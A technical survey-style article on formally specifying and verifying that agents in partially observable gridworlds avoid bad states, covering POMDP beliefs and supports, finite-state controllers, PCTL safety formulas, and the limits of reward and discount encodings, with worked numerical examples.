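# Specifying and verifying safety for agents in partially observable gridworlds

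## An agent on a grid that cannot see its exact state

A partially observable gridworld is a simulated environment in which an agent, usually a robot, moves from cell to cell on a small map while its sensors give it incomplete information about where it is or what is near it. Moves sometimes fail, and some cells are fatal. Researchers in planning, reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and error on rewards) and formal verification (proving properties of a system from a mathematical model of it) use these environments to study how to state precisely that an agent must stay out of the fatal cells, and how to check that it does. This is difficult because a move that is harmless in one cell may be deadly in another, and the agent may be unable to tell the two cells apart.

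The standard model for such an agent is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

### States, moves and holes

The POMDP builds on a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees its state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP as a tuple (S, A, T, R), where S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the agent ends in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking that action in that state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached the current state.

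*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the model with a robot on a map four cells wide and three high. Each cell is a state. The actions are up, down, left and right, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. If the robot tries to go right from cell (0, 1), T assigns probability 0.9 to cell (1, 1) and 0.1 to cell (0, 1). Some cells are bad states, which one can picture as holes, and stepping off the edge of the map counts as falling into one.

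Modellers usually make a hole absorbing, which means that the agent stays there with probability one whatever action it takes. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) adopts this convention for both bad states and goal states. The convention loses nothing important, since the agent's behaviour after a fatal fall doesn't matter. It also simplifies the question of safety, because checking whether the agent is in a hole now is enough to tell whether it has ever fallen into one.

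A state can include more than the agent's position. The state of a rover with a battery also includes its charge level, and the state of a robot with a pursuer also includes the pursuer's position, so a six-by-six grid can have several thousand states. Much of the work on safety leaves out the reward function, because whether the robot can stay out of the holes does not depend on the rewards it receives elsewhere.

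### What the sensors report

A POMDP has the same states, actions and transitions as an MDP, but the agent cannot observe the state directly. Leaving rewards aside, it is a tuple (S, A, T, Z, O, b₀). Z is the finite set of observations the agent can receive, O(z | s) is the probability of receiving observation z in state s, and b₀ gives the probability of each starting state. In some versions, the observation also depends on the last action.

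How much the agent misses depends on the observation function O. Chakraborty and colleagues' robot sees only the colour of its current cell, so all cells of one colour look the same to it. In *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions* (Winterer, Junges and colleagues, 2017), the agent always sees its own position, but it sees other moving objects only when they are close by and no wall hides them. Observations can also be noisy. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building to which a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. O can also model a camera whose images are processed by a neural network, as in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026). O(z | s) is then the probability that the network outputs label z when the true state is s, and the model omits everything else about the images.

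Many papers on verification assume that each state produces exactly one observation, with no noise. A modeller can still represent a noisy sensor by moving the noise into the state, treating "in this cell with the sensor beeping" and "in this cell with the sensor silent" as two different states. Junges and colleagues point out that this kind of translation takes only polynomial time, so results for noiseless sensors carry over to noisy ones, though the model becomes larger.

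### Histories, policies and beliefs

An agent that cannot see its state can choose actions based only on its history, which is the sequence of observations it has received and actions it has taken so far. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on this history. If two runs through different cells produce the same history, the policy must pick the same action in both, even if that action is safe in one run and fatal in the other.

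The simplest policy chooses an action from the latest observation alone. The office robot would then do the same thing at every spot that looks alike, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". Choosing at random among several actions helps somewhat, since a fixed response to each observation tends to trap the robot in loops. Randomness loses this advantage once a policy can use the full history, at least when the aim is to avoid bad states for ever. Chakraborty and colleagues rely on a known result that the best deterministic policy does as well in this case as any randomised one.

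Histories grow without limit, so it helps to summarize them with a belief. The belief assigns to each state the probability that the agent is in it, given the actions and observations so far. If the model is correct, the history gives no further information about the current state once the belief is known.

After an action a and an observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

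b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(z | b, a)

The sum gives the probability that the action has taken the agent to s′, before the new reading is taken into account. The factor O(z | s′) then weights that probability by how likely the reading z is in s′. The denominator is the total probability of receiving z, found by summing the numerator over all states s′. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

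Suppose a robot is in cell A with probability 0.8 and in cell B with probability 0.2. There is a hole to the right of B but not to the right of A. The robot's sensor beeps with probability 0.9 in B and 0.1 in A. The robot stands still and takes one reading, so the prediction step leaves its belief unchanged and only the weighting step matters.

| | Cell A | Cell B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the reading | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
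| Weighted by silence | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.74 |
| Belief after silence | 0.973 | 0.027 | 1 |
| Weighted by a beep | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Belief after a beep | 0.308 | 0.692 | 1 |

After silence the probability of B is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.027. After a beep it is 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. Although the sensor is right nine times in ten, there is still almost one chance in three that the robot is in A after a beep, because A was much more likely to begin with.

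Moves also change the belief, even when the observations look uninformative. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four cells in which the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into the end of the corridor stays put. The robot starts with a belief of one third in each of the identical cells. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450 for cells one, two and four. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, its belief is 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736, because failing to see the goal twice is evidence that the robot was already east of it.

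### The belief support

The belief support is the set of states that have nonzero probability under the belief. In the two-cell example, the support is {A, B} before the reading and after either silence or a beep, even though the probability of B varies between 0.027 and 0.69.

B stays in the support however many silent readings the agent receives. Each one divides the odds of B against A by nine, and after ten in a row the probability of B is about 7 in 100 billion. A state leaves the support only when the agent receives an observation that is impossible in that state, or when no possible move could have led to it. If the sensor never gave a false alarm in A, a single beep would cut the support to {B}.

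Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, write the update of a support B after action a and observation z as

B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(z | s′) > 0 }

The formula depends only on which moves and readings are possible, not on how probable they are, so a designer who knows that a wheel sometimes slips, but not how often, can still track the support exactly. This is an advantage because it is usually easier to list correctly what can happen than to estimate how often it happens. There are also only finitely many supports, whereas the possible beliefs form a continuum. The drawback is that a method that uses only the support cannot take probabilities into account. In the example with the two cells, it must treat the robot the same way whether it heard a beep or silence.

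The number of possible supports is finite but can be large, because a set of n states has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, and any of them might be a support if the states all look alike.

### Policies with a fixed memory

A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed, finite memory. It doesn't need the model and arithmetic that tracking a belief requires at every step. Chakraborty and colleagues write it as a tuple (N, γ, δ, n₀), where N is a finite set of memory nodes and n₀ is the starting node. When the controller is in node n and observes z, it takes action γ(n, z) and moves to node δ(n, z).

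On the four-by-three map, a controller with four nodes is enough for a reasonable plan. The robot goes right three times, then alternates between going up until it reaches a blue cell and down until it reaches a gray one. The controller counts attempted moves, whether or not they succeed. All three moves to the right succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, which puts the robot in the last column, where it can move up and down forever without meeting a hole. A single-node controller that always goes right does much worse because it cannot count moves. It takes the robot off the edge of the map within four steps with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66, and if the robot keeps going, it is certain to end in a bad state eventually.

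How much memory a good controller needs depends on the sensors as well as the map. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with a puzzle in which an agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it, and can listen before opening either. When listening gives the correct side with probability 0.85, a small controller is optimal. When the probability is 0.65, the agent should open a door only after hearing the tiger on one side five more times than on the other, and the controller needs many more nodes to track that difference. For some problems with only two states, the optimal policy has to count without an upper limit, so no finite controller can reproduce it.

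### Where the model came from, and why researchers use grids

The POMDP is older than most of the work on safe agents. Åström (1965) treated the problem within control theory in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Operations researchers then applied it to practical decisions. Smallwood and Sondik, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), used the example of machine maintenance, where the operator sees the machine's output but not its internal condition. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra later brought these results into artificial intelligence and compared them with the planning methods used there. They stress that the model makes no distinction between acting to change the world and acting to gain information. For example, a robot should stop to scan a room only if the information is worth the delay,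 just as it would weigh any other action.

None of this requires a grid, but grids are popular for testing safety because the bad states are easy to define as particular cells or as two robots sharing a cell. The models are also small enough for software to examine every state, and an experimenter can vary the sensing limits without changing the rest of the problem. Winterer and colleagues restrict how far the agent sees by changing one function in the model, and they add cameras to the map to make more positions visible. Chakraborty and colleagues limit sensing much further in their experiments, which use random grids of up to 20 by 20 cells where a tenth of the cells are holes and the robot cannot tell any safe cell from any other.

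Much of the experimental work uses six grids that Junges and colleagues assembled from earlier problems. In Obstacle, a robot must cross a field of fixed traps to reach an exit. It is unsure where it started and how far each move carries it, and it sees only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. In Refuel, a rover must travel from one corner to the opposite one, around an obstacle on the diagonal, without emptying its battery. Its readings of its position and charge are noisy. In Evade, a robot must reach a destination without being caught by a faster pursuer, and it can see only a short distance unless it gives up a move to scan the whole grid. In Avoid, a robot must cross to the far corner while keeping clear of patrols that follow fixed routes at uncertain speeds. In Intercept, the robot is the pursuer and must meet another agent before that agent leaves by one of two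 exits. In Rocks, the robot must bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone and leave dangerous ones alone, and it can be certain which kind a rock is only by testing it from a neighbouring cell.

Carr, Junges and colleagues trained agents on all six grids with and without a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022). A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. Researchers still use these grids. Scarbro and Mangal tested on Obstacle and Refuel in 2026, and Chakraborty and colleagues tested on Refuel and Rocks. Junges and colleagues report the sizes below for the smaller version of each grid.

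| Grid | States | Observations | Belief supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (6 × 6) | 37 | 4 | 1.1 billion |
| Refuel (6 × 6, battery of 8) | 270 | 36 | 560 trillion |
| Evade (6 × 6, view of 2) | 4,232 | 2,202 | 110 million |
| Avoid (6 × 6, view of 3) | 5,976 | 3,300 | 1,100 trillion |
| Intercept (7 × 7, view of 1) | 4,705 | 2,002 | 64 billion |
| Rocks (4 × 4) | 331 | 65 | 350,000 |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a grid is. Evade has more than a hundred times as many states as Obstacle but about a tenth as many belief supports, because its 2,202 different observations narrow down the state far better than Obstacle's four. The larger, eight-by-eight Obstacle grid has only 65 states but 2.9 × 10¹⁷ belief supports, almost exactly 2⁵⁸. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe this grid as having five traps and one exit. If the 65th state is a separate starting state with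 its own observation, as the count suggests, then the remaining 58 cells look identical to the robot, and nearly every possible support is a set of those cells.

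## Ways to state that bad states must be avoided

When moves can fail at random and different cells look alike, "the robot must stay out of the holes" can mean that the robot never falls in, that it rarely does, or that it stays out until the end of a shift. A controller can meet one of these requirements and fail another, so a proof that a robot is safe shows only that it meets the requirement stated in the formula.

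### Four demands and their formulas

Requirements to avoid bad states can be written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In the formulas here, "bad" labels the bad states and "goal" labels the goal states. A run of the robot satisfies F bad ("finally bad") if it enters a bad state at some step, and G ¬bad ("globally not bad") if it never does. It satisfies ¬bad U goal ("not bad until goal") if it reaches a goal state without entering a bad state first. The model, the starting belief b₀ and a policy σ determine the probability of each of these events, written Prσ.

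| Demand | Formula |
|---|---|
| Almost-sure avoidance | Prσ(G ¬bad) = 1 |
| Threshold safety | Prσ(G ¬bad) > α, for a chosen α below 1 |
| Avoidance over H steps | Prσ(no bad state up to step H) > α |
| Reach-avoid | Prσ(¬bad U goal) = 1, or > α |

The first three rows run from strongest to weakest. A policy that avoids bad states almost surely meets threshold safety for every α, and a policy that meets threshold safety meets the same bound over any number of steps. Reach-avoid also requires the robot to reach a goal. If goal states are absorbing, reach-avoid implies avoidance with the same probability, because a robot that has reached the goal can no longer enter a bad state. If goal states are not absorbing, a robot can reach the goal, then drive into a hole, and still satisfy ¬bad U goal. A designer who wants the robot to avoid bad states after arrival too can write G ¬bad ∧ F goal. *Point-Based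 Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses this form as an example.

The probability of avoiding bad states depends heavily on the number of steps considered. On the four-by-three map, the controller that always goes right cannot take the robot off the edge in three steps, so it avoids bad states with probability one over that period, but it is certain to fail eventually.

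A short horizon can also miss a danger just beyond it. Pranger (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a lecture at Graz University of Technology, applies the rule "do not step onto lava within two steps" to a small grid. The rule blocks any move with a risk above 0.05 over those two steps, even if the robot takes the safest action afterwards. The figures are consistent with a robot that moves as intended with probability 0.91 and slips in each other direction with probability 0.03. Next to the lava, the rule allows only the move directly away from it, which has a risk of 0.0318. One row further out, it allows every move, including the move towards the lava, which has a risk of 0.0273. Two rows further out, every move has a risk of exactly zero. The short horizon does no harm on this grid because the robot can still turn round. But if the only way forward were a one-way corridor to the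 lava, the same rule would let the robot enter the corridor.

Demands with no time limit have the opposite difficulty. A robot that runs a one in a hundred risk at every step survives 10 steps with probability 0.90, 100 steps with probability 0.37, and forever with probability zero. Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee for robots with imperfect cameras weakens over time in the same way. They bound the probability that a single step is safe and raise that bound to the power H, the number of steps. They warn that the result can become uninformative over long horizons even when the robot does well in trials.

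Chakraborty and colleagues prove that, among the runs that avoid bad states forever, all but a set of probability zero reach a belief from which some policy avoids bad states almost surely. A policy can therefore meet threshold safety only if enough of its runs reach such a belief.

### Why it helps to make bad states absorbing

Because a robot never leaves an absorbing bad state, "bad at some step up to t" and "bad at step t" are the same event, and

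Pr(failure by step t) = Σ Pr(the robot is in s at step t), summed over the bad states s.

For a fixed controller, software can compute the probability of reaching a bad state within t steps by multiplying the vector of state probabilities by the transition matrix t times and adding up the entries for the bad states. Pranger computes avoidance over a fixed number of steps this way. The sum can only grow with t, and its limit is the probability of ever failing. Bouton and colleagues compute the same limit with planning software that handles only rewards. They end the run when the robot enters a labelled state and give a reward of 1 at that point, so the expected total reward equals the probability of reaching such a state.

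The convention does not suit a designer who cares about what happens after a failure. For example, if the bad state is a puddle and the robot should still return home after getting wet, the designer can instead add a yes-or-no "has been wet" entry to the state, which at most doubles the number of states.

### When probability zero means impossible

For pure avoidance in a finite model, a failure probability of zero means that no possible run fails. Any possible run that fails does so after finitely many steps, each with positive probability. The product of those probabilities is positive, so even one such run makes the failure probability positive.

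The same reasoning does not work for reaching a goal. Suppose a robot stands next to the goal and each attempt to move there fails with probability 0.1. The robot could fail forever, but the probability of n failures in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows. It therefore reaches the goal almost surely, meaning with probability 1. Junges and colleagues point out this difference between almost-sure and sure reachability.

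Whether a policy avoids bad states almost surely depends only on which transitions and observations are possible, so checking this requires only the belief support, the set of states the agent could be in. For reach-avoid specifications, Junges and colleagues count a support as bad if it contains any bad state, but as having reached the goal only if every state in it is a goal state.

Almost-sure avoidance is also a strict requirement, because a one-in-a-billion chance of failure violates it just as a 50% chance does.

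### The two cells again

The two-cell example shows how much the demands differ. The robot starts in cell A with probability 0.8 and in cell B, which has a hole to its right, with probability 0.2. In this version, the robot takes one reading, decides whether to attempt a single step to the right, and then stops for good. An attempted step succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in place.

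After silence, the robot is in B with probability 0.027, so an attempted step has a risk of 0.9 × 0.027, or 0.024. After a beep, the risk is 0.9 × 0.692, or 0.62. Silence has probability 0.74 and a beep 0.26, which gives the totals below.

| Policy | Risk after silence | Risk after a beep | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never step | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step only after silence | 0.024 | 0 | 0.018 |
| Step only after a beep | 0 | 0.62 | 0.162 |
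| Always step | 0.024 | 0.62 | 0.18 |

Almost-sure avoidance forbids the step after either reading, because B stays in the belief support in both cases. If the designer accepts a total risk of 0.02, the robot may step when the sensor is silent. If the designer accepts 0.2, the robot can ignore its sensor, and every policy in the table qualifies, even the one that steps only when the sensor signals the hole.

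### A bound at the start and a bound at every belief

The policy that always steps has a total risk of 0.18, which is within a bound of 0.2. Yet after a beep, the robot steps even though its belief puts the risk at 0.62. The total is an average over the readings the robot might get: 0.74 × 0.024 + 0.26 × 0.62 = 0.18. A bound on the total therefore lets low risk after some readings offset high risk after others. A stricter requirement applies the bound at every belief the robot can reach, and with a limit of 0.2 it rules out stepping after a beep. Any policy that meets the bound at every belief also meets it at the start, but a policy can meet it at the start and exceed it later.

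Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found the same behaviour when the limit is a budget of expected damage rather than a probability. Their rover can take tunnel A, which earns more, or tunnel B, which is certainly free of rocks. Tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.5, rocks do 10 units of damage, and the budget is 5. A sensor that is right with probability 0.8 then indicates rocks in A, which raises the expected damage there to 8. The optimal policy still takes A, although B remains open, because its expected damage averaged over both possible readings is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, which is within the budget. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction" and stress that it comes from the way the problem is posed, so a better algorithm will not remove it. It also makes plans inconsistent, since a rover that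 replanned after the bad reading with the same budget would choose B.

To fix this, they require that the expected damage so far plus the expected future damage stay within the budget after every history the policy can produce. This rules out tunnel A after a bad reading but permits it after a good one, when the expected damage is only 2.

The every-belief version needs some care when it bounds a probability. Suppose the robot steps after silence, at an accepted risk of 0.024, falls, and feels itself fall. The probability that it has failed is now one, which exceeds any limit. A bound that applied at every belief would therefore exclude every policy with some chance of a noticeable fall, and would amount to almost-sure avoidance. The workable reading applies the bound to every decision the robot makes before it is known to have fallen. Ho and colleagues avoid the problem by counting each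 past action at its expected cost under the belief at the time, so later observations do not change that cost. No such fix exists when an unfavourable observation leaves the robot with no acceptable action. No policy then satisfies the every-belief version, however sensible its earlier choices were.

Which version is right depends on who bears the risk. A bound at the start may be enough for an operator who runs a thousand identical robots and cares about the total number of wrecks. Someone standing next to one robot when its sensor beeps will want a bound that still holds given that reading. One intermediate form, used in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), sets the threshold at the starting state but tracks the "incurred risk" along each run, which is how much riskier the choices so far have been than those of the safest policy.

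### Probabilistic computation tree logic

Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, gives these demands a fixed grammar that software can process. A state formula is true or false at a state. It may be a label such as "bad", a combination of state formulas with "not", "and" and "or", or an expression P≥q[φ], which is true if runs from that state satisfy φ with probability at least q. A path formula φ is true or false of a whole run. The basic path formulas are X Φ (Φ holds at the next step), Φ₁ U Φ₂ (Φ₁ holds until Φ₂ does), and the "weak until" Φ₁ W Φ₂, which is also true if Φ₁ holds forever and Φ₂ never does. F and G are abbreviations, and many versions add a step limit to U and F.

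In this notation, avoiding bad states forever with probability at least 0.8 is written P≥0.8[G ¬bad], or equivalently P≤0.2[F bad]. The same bound over 50 steps is P≤0.2[F≤50 bad]. A reach-avoid requirement, such as reaching the goal without first entering a bad state with probability at least 0.9, is P≥0.9[¬bad U goal].

Such a formula does not specify whether every policy must satisfy it or only one. Norman, Parker and Zou, in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems*, separate the two problems for POMDPs. Verification requires the formula to hold under every policy, so for P≤0.2[F bad] one compares the highest failure probability of any policy with the limit of 0.2. Synthesis requires finding only one policy that satisfies the formula, so one compares the lowest failure probability with the limit. In the two-cell example, the highest is 0.18 and the lowest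 is 0, so synthesis succeeds with a limit of either 0.2 or 0.1, but verification succeeds only with 0.2.

Not every PCTL formula about danger is a safety property in the technical sense. Katoen, Song and Zhang (2014), in *Probably Safe or Live*, call a property safe if every violation already shows in the first so many steps of the system's tree of possible runs, so that nothing later can repair it. They then identify a safe fragment of PCTL. It contains:

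- labels and negated labels, and combinations of safe formulas with "and" and "or"
- P≥q[X Φ] and P≥q[Φ₁ W Φ₂], where the formulas inside are safe
- P≤q[Φ₁ U Φ₂], where the negations of both inner formulas are safe.

Every formula in the fragment is a safety property, and every safety property that PCTL can express without strict inequalities has an equivalent formula in the fragment.

The safe fragment excludes strict inequalities because a finite number of steps cannot always prove that one has been violated. Suppose that at each step a robot falls with probability 0.4, reaches the exit with probability 0.4 and otherwise stays where it is. Its probability of having fallen is 0.4 after one step, 0.48 after two and 0.496 after three, and it approaches 0.5 without reaching it. The robot violates the requirement that its probability of ever falling be "less than 0.5", but no finite number of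 steps proves this. It satisfies "at most 0.5", and any violation of that requirement can be proved in a finite number of steps. Chakraborty and colleagues' threshold safety requires a probability strictly above α, so it falls just outside the safe fragment, while the version with "at least α" falls inside it. The difference has little practical effect on a robot, but it affects which proof methods apply.

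The formula P≥0.9[¬bad U goal] is outside the fragment because a robot that has not reached the goal might still reach it, so no finite period of wandering proves a violation. Katoen and colleagues show that replacing U with W gives the safety part of this formula, which requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot avoids bad states either until it reaches the goal or forever.

### Probability bounds inside probability bounds

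A state formula can contain P, so bounds can nest, and nesting gives a way to limit the danger of the situations a robot gets into as well as its total risk. Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, look for policies that satisfy such formulas. Their main example has the form

P≥p[ G P≥0.6[ ¬danger W goal ] ]

A state satisfies the inner bound if a robot starting there has a probability of at least 0.6 of avoiding danger until it reaches the goal, or forever if it never reaches it. The outer bound requires that, with probability at least p, the robot visits only states that satisfy the inner bound. The aim is to make p as large as possible.

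The test is a seven-by-seven grid with unsafe edges, a goal at the top and a wall down the middle that the robot cannot cross. The ground is extremely slippery near the left edge and moderately slippery on the right. The best policy for the nested formula enters the right-hand corridor and tries to stay in the fifth column. On average, the robot ends up in unsafe states more often on this route than it would on the left, but it is less likely to reach a state where its chance of staying safe is below 0.6. On the left, the robot presumably has a good chance of staying safe until it slides towards the slippery edge, where that chance becomes low.

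In a smaller example of this effect, both bounds in the nested formula are 7/12, or about 0.58. The policy with the least total risk avoids the bad states with probability 3/4, but it fails the formula because only half of its runs avoid states where the chance of staying safe is below 7/12. Another policy has a higher total risk but passes because two thirds of its runs avoid such states.

The nested formula makes the robot fall more often, which has no benefit if every fall is equally bad. It makes sense where being in a hopeless position is itself a harm, or where somebody has to justify each decision as the robot makes it. Setting the outer bound to one does not help, because the formula then reduces to almost-sure avoidance. If the robot can fall at all, some run enters a bad state, where the probability of staying safe is zero.

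Ohlmann and colleagues find policies by assigning each state a set of guaranteed probabilities, one for each bound in the formula. A guarantee at one state is sound if it is no larger than the average of the guarantees at the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. They prove that a policy satisfies the whole formula if it respects these local conditions at every state. Their algorithm starts with what some policy can guarantee with certainty and works backwards until the guarantees at the starting state are high enough. It covers a part of safe PCTL without "or" and "next", and it finds a policy whenever some policy could meet slightly higher bounds.

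All of this assumes that the robot sees its state. Under partial observability, a nested formula applies its inner bound to the true state, while a bound at every belief applies to what the robot can know. Suppose the risk at the moment of decision must be at most 0.2. The robot that always steps meets this limit 80 percent of the time when risk is judged by the true state (whenever it is in A), but 74 percent of the time when risk is judged by belief (whenever there is silence). For the robot that steps only after silence, the belief figure is the higher one, at 100 percent compared with 98 percent by true state. The robot can act only on the belief version, but beliefs form a continuum, whereas Ohlmann and colleagues' algorithm keeps a separate set of guarantees for each of finitely many states. Norman and colleagues leave nesting out of their logic for POMDPs, partly because it makes synthesis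 much harder.

### Safety by doing nothing

The safest policy in the two-cell example is never to step. In general, a robot that can stand still on safe ground satisfies any avoid specification by staying there. Even Chakraborty and colleagues' four-node controller, once it succeeds, only moves up and down the last column. Researchers therefore often use reach-avoid specifications, which a robot can't satisfy by standing still.

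Junges and colleagues distinguish between avoiding bad states and also reaching a goal in the sets of belief supports they compute. In a "deadlock-free" set, the robot always has an action that keeps it inside, which is enough for avoidance. In a "productive" set, every support also has a route to the goal that never risks leaving the set, but the robot may still stay in the set without taking that route. Junges and colleagues prove that the robot reaches the goal almost surely if its policy is fair. A fair policy keeps trying every permitted action in any support the robot keeps returning to. Picking at random among all the permitted actions is one such policy.

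One weakness of reach-avoid with a probability below one is that it counts falling and staying at home as the same kind of failure. If there is a goal to the right of cell A, a robot that always steps reaches it with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and falls with probability 0.18. A robot that steps only after silence reaches it with probability 0.648 and falls with probability 0.018. A search for the highest reach-avoid probability picks the first robot, although it is only 0.072 more likely to arrive and is 0.162 more likely to fall. Separate bounds on falling and arriving avoid this. The second robot satisfies P≤0.02[F bad] ∧ P≥0.6[F goal], and the first does not. A single policy has to meet both bounds, but Norman and colleagues' logic allows only one bound per formula, so a tool based on it could return a different policy for each.

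The formula ¬bad U goal sets no deadline for reaching the goal, though a step limit on U adds one. It also does not suit endless tasks, such as patrolling. For such tasks, Bouton and colleagues give the formula GF a, "keep visiting a", which a designer can combine with G ¬bad.

### Bad states the robot cannot see

A robot may enter a bad state without noticing, for example by rolling over contaminated ground or coming into view of a camera it cannot detect. Some definitions exclude such cases. Chakraborty and colleagues specify what is bad as a set of observations. The model checker PRISM has the same restriction. According to its manual page *Partially Observable Models*, PRISM requires the target of a property to be observable, meaning that if one state satisfies it, so must every other state with the same observation. The same applies to the condition that must hold before the target.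 In the two-cell example, PRISM would reject the requirement "never be in B" because A and B give the same observation after silence.

Norman and colleagues turn the POMDP into a fully observable model whose states are beliefs, and look for the probability of reaching a belief that lies wholly within the target. Each state in their models gives exactly one observation, so all states in a belief's support give the same observation. If the target is observable, each belief is therefore either entirely inside it or entirely outside it. If the target is hidden, a belief can put, say, 3 percent of its probability inside it, and whether the robot has reached the target no longer has a yes-or-no answer.

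To specify avoidance, a designer can change the model so that each hidden bad state is absorbing and has its own observation, such as "failed". The real robot gets no such signal, but the change does not affect any policy's probability of failure. The signal appears only after a failure, when no action can undo it, and until then the robot receives the same observations in both models. The real robot can therefore run the resulting policy unchanged, though it will carry on after a failure it has not noticed. If carrying on does further damage, for example by spreading contamination, an absorbing state is the wrong model.

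Two smaller adjustments are often necessary. PRISM's list of supported properties for POMDPs includes F and U but not G, so one finds the highest probability of G ¬bad by computing the lowest probability of F bad and subtracting it from 1. PRISM also computes values from only a single starting state. If a robot may start in A with probability 0.8 or in B with probability 0.2, the model needs an extra starting state whose first move leads to A or B with those probabilities. This move counts toward any step limit in the property.

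Bouton and colleagues' method does not require observable labels. Its belief includes the probability that the robot has already reached the labelled states, and the planner uses that probability directly. This keeps information that the rewritten model loses. If the robot steps after silence and the hole looks like ordinary floor, it should believe with probability 0.024 that it is in the hole. In the rewritten model, the absence of a "failed" signal reduces this probability to zero. The total risk is unaffected, but a bound at every belief would ignore the chance that the robot has already fallen.

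## Penalties and cost budgets as substitutes for a probability bound

Most software that plans or learns under partial observability takes rewards as input, not logical formulas. It looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with a discount factor λ below 1, so that a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by λᵗ. Rewards are practical because they arrive one step at a time, so an agent can learn from samples without knowing the transition probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) also point out in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that, for discounted rewards, there are learning algorithms with proven limits on how many mistakes they make. A designer who wants to use this software has to express "stay out of the holes" as numerical rewards.

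### One unit per fall

Chakraborty and colleagues do this by adding one state, q, to the model. Every bad state leads to q whatever the robot does, and the robot then stays in q for ever. An action taken in a bad state earns −1, and every other action, including those in q, earns 0. A run that falls passes through a bad state exactly once, so its rewards add up to −1, while a safe run adds up to 0. Averaging over runs gives

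E[total reward] = −Pr(F bad), and therefore Pr(G ¬bad) = 1 + E[total reward].

Without the silent state q, a robot in the hole would receive −1 at every step, so every failed run would total minus infinity. A policy that fails in one run out of a hundred would then score the same as one that fails in ninety-nine.

The encoding is exact only while the penalty is the sole reward. Suppose the two-cell robot also gains R for reaching a goal to the right of cell A, and loses P if it falls. Using the probabilities from the previous section, always stepping is worth 0.72R − 0.18P, stepping only after silence is worth 0.648R − 0.018P, and standing still is worth 0. The optimal policy is to always step if P is below 0.44R, step only after silence if P is between 0.44R and 36R, and never step if P is higher. Penalties of 10R and 30R therefore produce the same policy, with a 0.018 risk of falling, which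 the designer learns only after solving the problem.

### What a discount does to a late fall

Let T be the step at which the robot falls. With discounting, a fall costs λᵀ instead of 1, and the policy's score becomes

1 + E[discounted reward] = 1 − E[λᵀ],

where λᵀ counts as zero on runs with no fall. Chakraborty and colleagues use λ = 0.95, the default in their planner, DESPOT. At that setting a fall at step 50 counts as about 0.077 of an immediate fall, and one at step 100 as about 0.006.

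Discounting can rank two policies in the wrong order. A robot that is certain to fall at step 100 scores 0.994, while one that falls at step 1 with probability 0.01 and is otherwise safe forever scores 0.9905, so the planner chooses the first. Discounting also understates small risks that recur at every step. A robot with a 1 in 100 chance of falling at each step is certain to fall eventually, yet it scores 0.84. Raising the discount factor λ from 0.95 to 0.999 lowers that score to 0.09, but a robot with a 1 in 100,000 chance per step, which is also certain to fall eventually, still scores 0.99.

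Since λᵀ is at most 1, the discounted score is never lower than the true probability of staying safe. If the score is below the threshold α, the true probability is too, but a score above α does not show that the policy meets the threshold.

### Why no discounted reward is exact

Alur and colleagues prove that choosing better rewards cannot remove the problem when the designer knows the states, their labels and the actions, but not the transition probabilities. They construct a small model in which, for every choice of rewards and discount factor, some transition probabilities make the policy that maximizes reward differ from the one most likely to meet the specification. Their proof is for reaching a goal, and they state that it adapts easily to safety.

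A version of the argument applies to safety. Suppose a robot on a ledge can stay there or jump to a second ledge. If staying is perfectly safe and every jump is fatal, any usable reward must give staying a higher discounted total, by some margin. Now suppose the robot slips off the first ledge with a tiny probability at each step, and a jump succeeds with a tiny probability. If both probabilities are small enough, the discounted totals hardly change, because nearly all their weight is on the early steps, and staying still has the higher total. But a robot that stays is now certain to fall eventually, while one that jumps has some chance of being safe forever. The argument allows rewards that depend on the entire history, and it covers POMDPs because an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state.

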